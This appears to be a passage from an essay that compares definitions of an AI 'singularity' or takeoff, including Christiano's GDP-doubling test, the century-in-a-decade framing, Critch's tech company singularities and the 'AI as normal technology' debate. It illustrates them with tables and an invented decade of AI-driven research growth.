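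A third problem is that output can jump even if AI improves gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part is tiny until shortly before it overtakes the rest, total output hardly moves for years and then leaps. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI and people can do the same work, so total output is the sum of what they produce. It concludes that a leap depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of about three a year.

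The next table repeats the calculation with human output growing by 3 per cent a year.

| AI output each year | AI output, compared with human output, when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the economy in the four years before | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 97% | 119% | Slow |
| Quadruples | 49% | 67% | Fast |
| Grows tenfold | 12% | 26% | Fast |

AI output grows at a steady percentage rate in every row, but the economy passes or fails the test depending on whether that output triples or quadruples. Christiano's test is therefore well defined as a statement about GDP, but it is a poor guide to whether AI has improved suddenly.

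### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe rapid change by how much progress would fit into a short time, using the example of the past hundred years of discoveries and inventions compressed into ten. If the compressed decade had begun in 1925, people would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would have shrunk to about eight months, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis to about 31 hours. The acceleration would be uneven, because people would not think, vote or negotiate ten times faster.

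*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this could happen once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. The paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that it would not require AI to improve itself or companies to keep adding computing power. Software would still have to become more efficient, but could do so more slowly than before. Many of the doubts about feedback loops that run to infinity therefore do not undermine the forecast.

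A century of progress has no standard unit, however. If we measure it by productivity that grows at 2 per cent a year, a century brings a sevenfold increase, and fitting that into ten years requires growth of about 22 per cent a year. Counting scientific discoveries would give a different answer, and the choice of discoveries would be open to the same biases as Kurzweil's milestones. For a fair test, we would choose the measures before the decade began, such as cancer survival, the cost of energy and the speed of travel, and estimate how far each would have gone in a century at its old pace. We would also have to specify whether an invention counts when researchers demonstrate it in a laboratory or when people use it.

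### Critch's tech company singularities

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a threshold for companies rather than machines. He defined a "tech company singularity" as the point when a technology company becomes able to lead the world in essentially any industry within about a year of its board and chief executive deciding to do so. A company with this ability would have passed the threshold even if it chose not to use it.

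One practical advantage of the definition is that governments already know which companies exist and who runs them, whereas nobody agrees on how to recognise a general intelligence. The definition also covers everything a company needs besides clever software, such as staff, factories, money and permission to operate. Critch uses the plural "singularities" because different companies could pass the threshold in different years.

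The unused ability is the hardest part to check. A company that took the lead in shipbuilding, insurance and medicine within a year of entering each would be strong evidence, but by then its rivals would have had little time to respond. Before that, outsiders would have to rely on trials in a few industries and guess about the rest. The threshold is still a much clearer condition than most singularities. It would describe what a particular company could do at a given time, and it could hold for years, though competitors might eventually take the ability away.

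### AI as a normal technology

Critch's company could become powerful without persuading others to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, think such persuasion is usually the slow part. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations reorganise their work around those products. Models can improve within months, while adoption takes decades.

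A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be important, as electricity was. Factories gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with large electric motors. Productivity rose only after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path, and to be adopted especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine. They also think people can and should stay in control of it.

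This is mainly an objection to the forecast that society will soon change beyond recognition, and it doesn't depend on the word "singularity". Prospect contrasts their view with forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's. He thinks that AI could make people almost unbelievably prosperous but that its goals are unknowable and dangerous.

One critic, oliviahelens, suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing the wish. She may be right about its readers, but their motives don't affect how long hospitals take to change. Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a stronger objection in 2025, arguing that adoption was already fast because doctors and other professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions.

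AI adoption can be both fast and slow in the same hospital. A doctor who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot has adopted AI in a day, while the hospital may take ten years to change its staffing, insurance and legal responsibilities. Adoption will therefore look faster in surveys that measure only whether people use AI than in figures on how much of the work has changed.

The disagreement becomes sharper if AI can speed up its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI system might plan a factory's new production line, train the staff and write the application to the regulator, none of which an electric motor could do. New companies built around AI could also take customers from those that were slow to adapt. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and several colleagues agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, but that strong AGI would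 not be one if it were deployed soon. They disagreed mainly about whether and when it would arrive.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani. They now describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that superintelligence would follow. But they still argue that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. They think societies should reform their institutions and become more resilient, rather than prepare only for superintelligence or defend the status quo.

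In their revised argument, they emphasize a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Nobody can check a new school policy the way a computer checks a proof, so AI's successes in mathematics in 2026 are weaker evidence about government or management than they might seem. If AI began to do equally well on open-ended work, this gap would no longer be a reason to expect slow change.

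Researchers could test the view by recording two dates for each job: when AI could first do it reliably, and when most organisations had reorganised around that ability. If the gap stayed at ten years or more, adoption would be determining the pace of change. If it shrank to a few months across many industries, including heavily regulated ones, the central claim would be wrong. The first date also needs careful checking. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) stresses the importance of independent evaluation, since a company's demonstration may not show what its system can do in ordinary use.

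### One decade under seven descriptions

An invented example shows how much the choice of description matters. Suppose that at the start of a decade AI matches the best human researchers, and laboratories start making discoveries ten times as fast. Hospitals, builders and governments change slowly. The share of working hours that involves AI rises from 5 to 30 per cent over the decade. World economic growth climbs from 3 per cent in the first year to 7 per cent in the tenth, so the economy ends up 60 per cent larger. At a steady 3 per cent, it would have been 34 per cent larger.

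| Description | What it notices | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth modes | Output would now double in 10 years instead of 23, far short of a sixtyfold speed-up | Nearly everything in the laboratories |
| Shalizi's historical comparison | Daily life has changed less than it did in the nineteenth century | Changes whose effects come later |
| More's surges | Research took off at once, while construction did not | How much the surges add up to |
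| Christiano's test | No four-year or one-year doubling yet, so no answer | The change in who does research |
| A century in a decade | A full century of discoveries | That most people do not yet benefit from them |
| Critch's threshold | No company can yet lead every industry within a year | How close the leading company has come |
| Normal technology | Adoption has held back the effects, as predicted | Dangers from a single powerful system that few people use |

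The facts in the example are not in dispute. A scientist could say that the world had changed more in those ten years than in the previous hundred, and an economist could call the decade fairly ordinary. Both would be right, because the scientist means discoveries and the economist means output. They could settle the matter by saying which quantity they meant, but not by invoking a singularity.

Now suppose that the obstacles to adoption disappear at the end of the tenth year, perhaps because robots become cheap and governments approve AI for most kinds of work. Output doubles in the eleventh year. It had grown by only 27 per cent over the previous four, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI had been as good as the best researchers for a decade. Hanson would have the first sign of a possible new growth mode, but need several more doublings at the same rate to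 confirm it. People would have had almost no warning from GDP alone, but could have had ten years to prepare if they had followed the laboratories.
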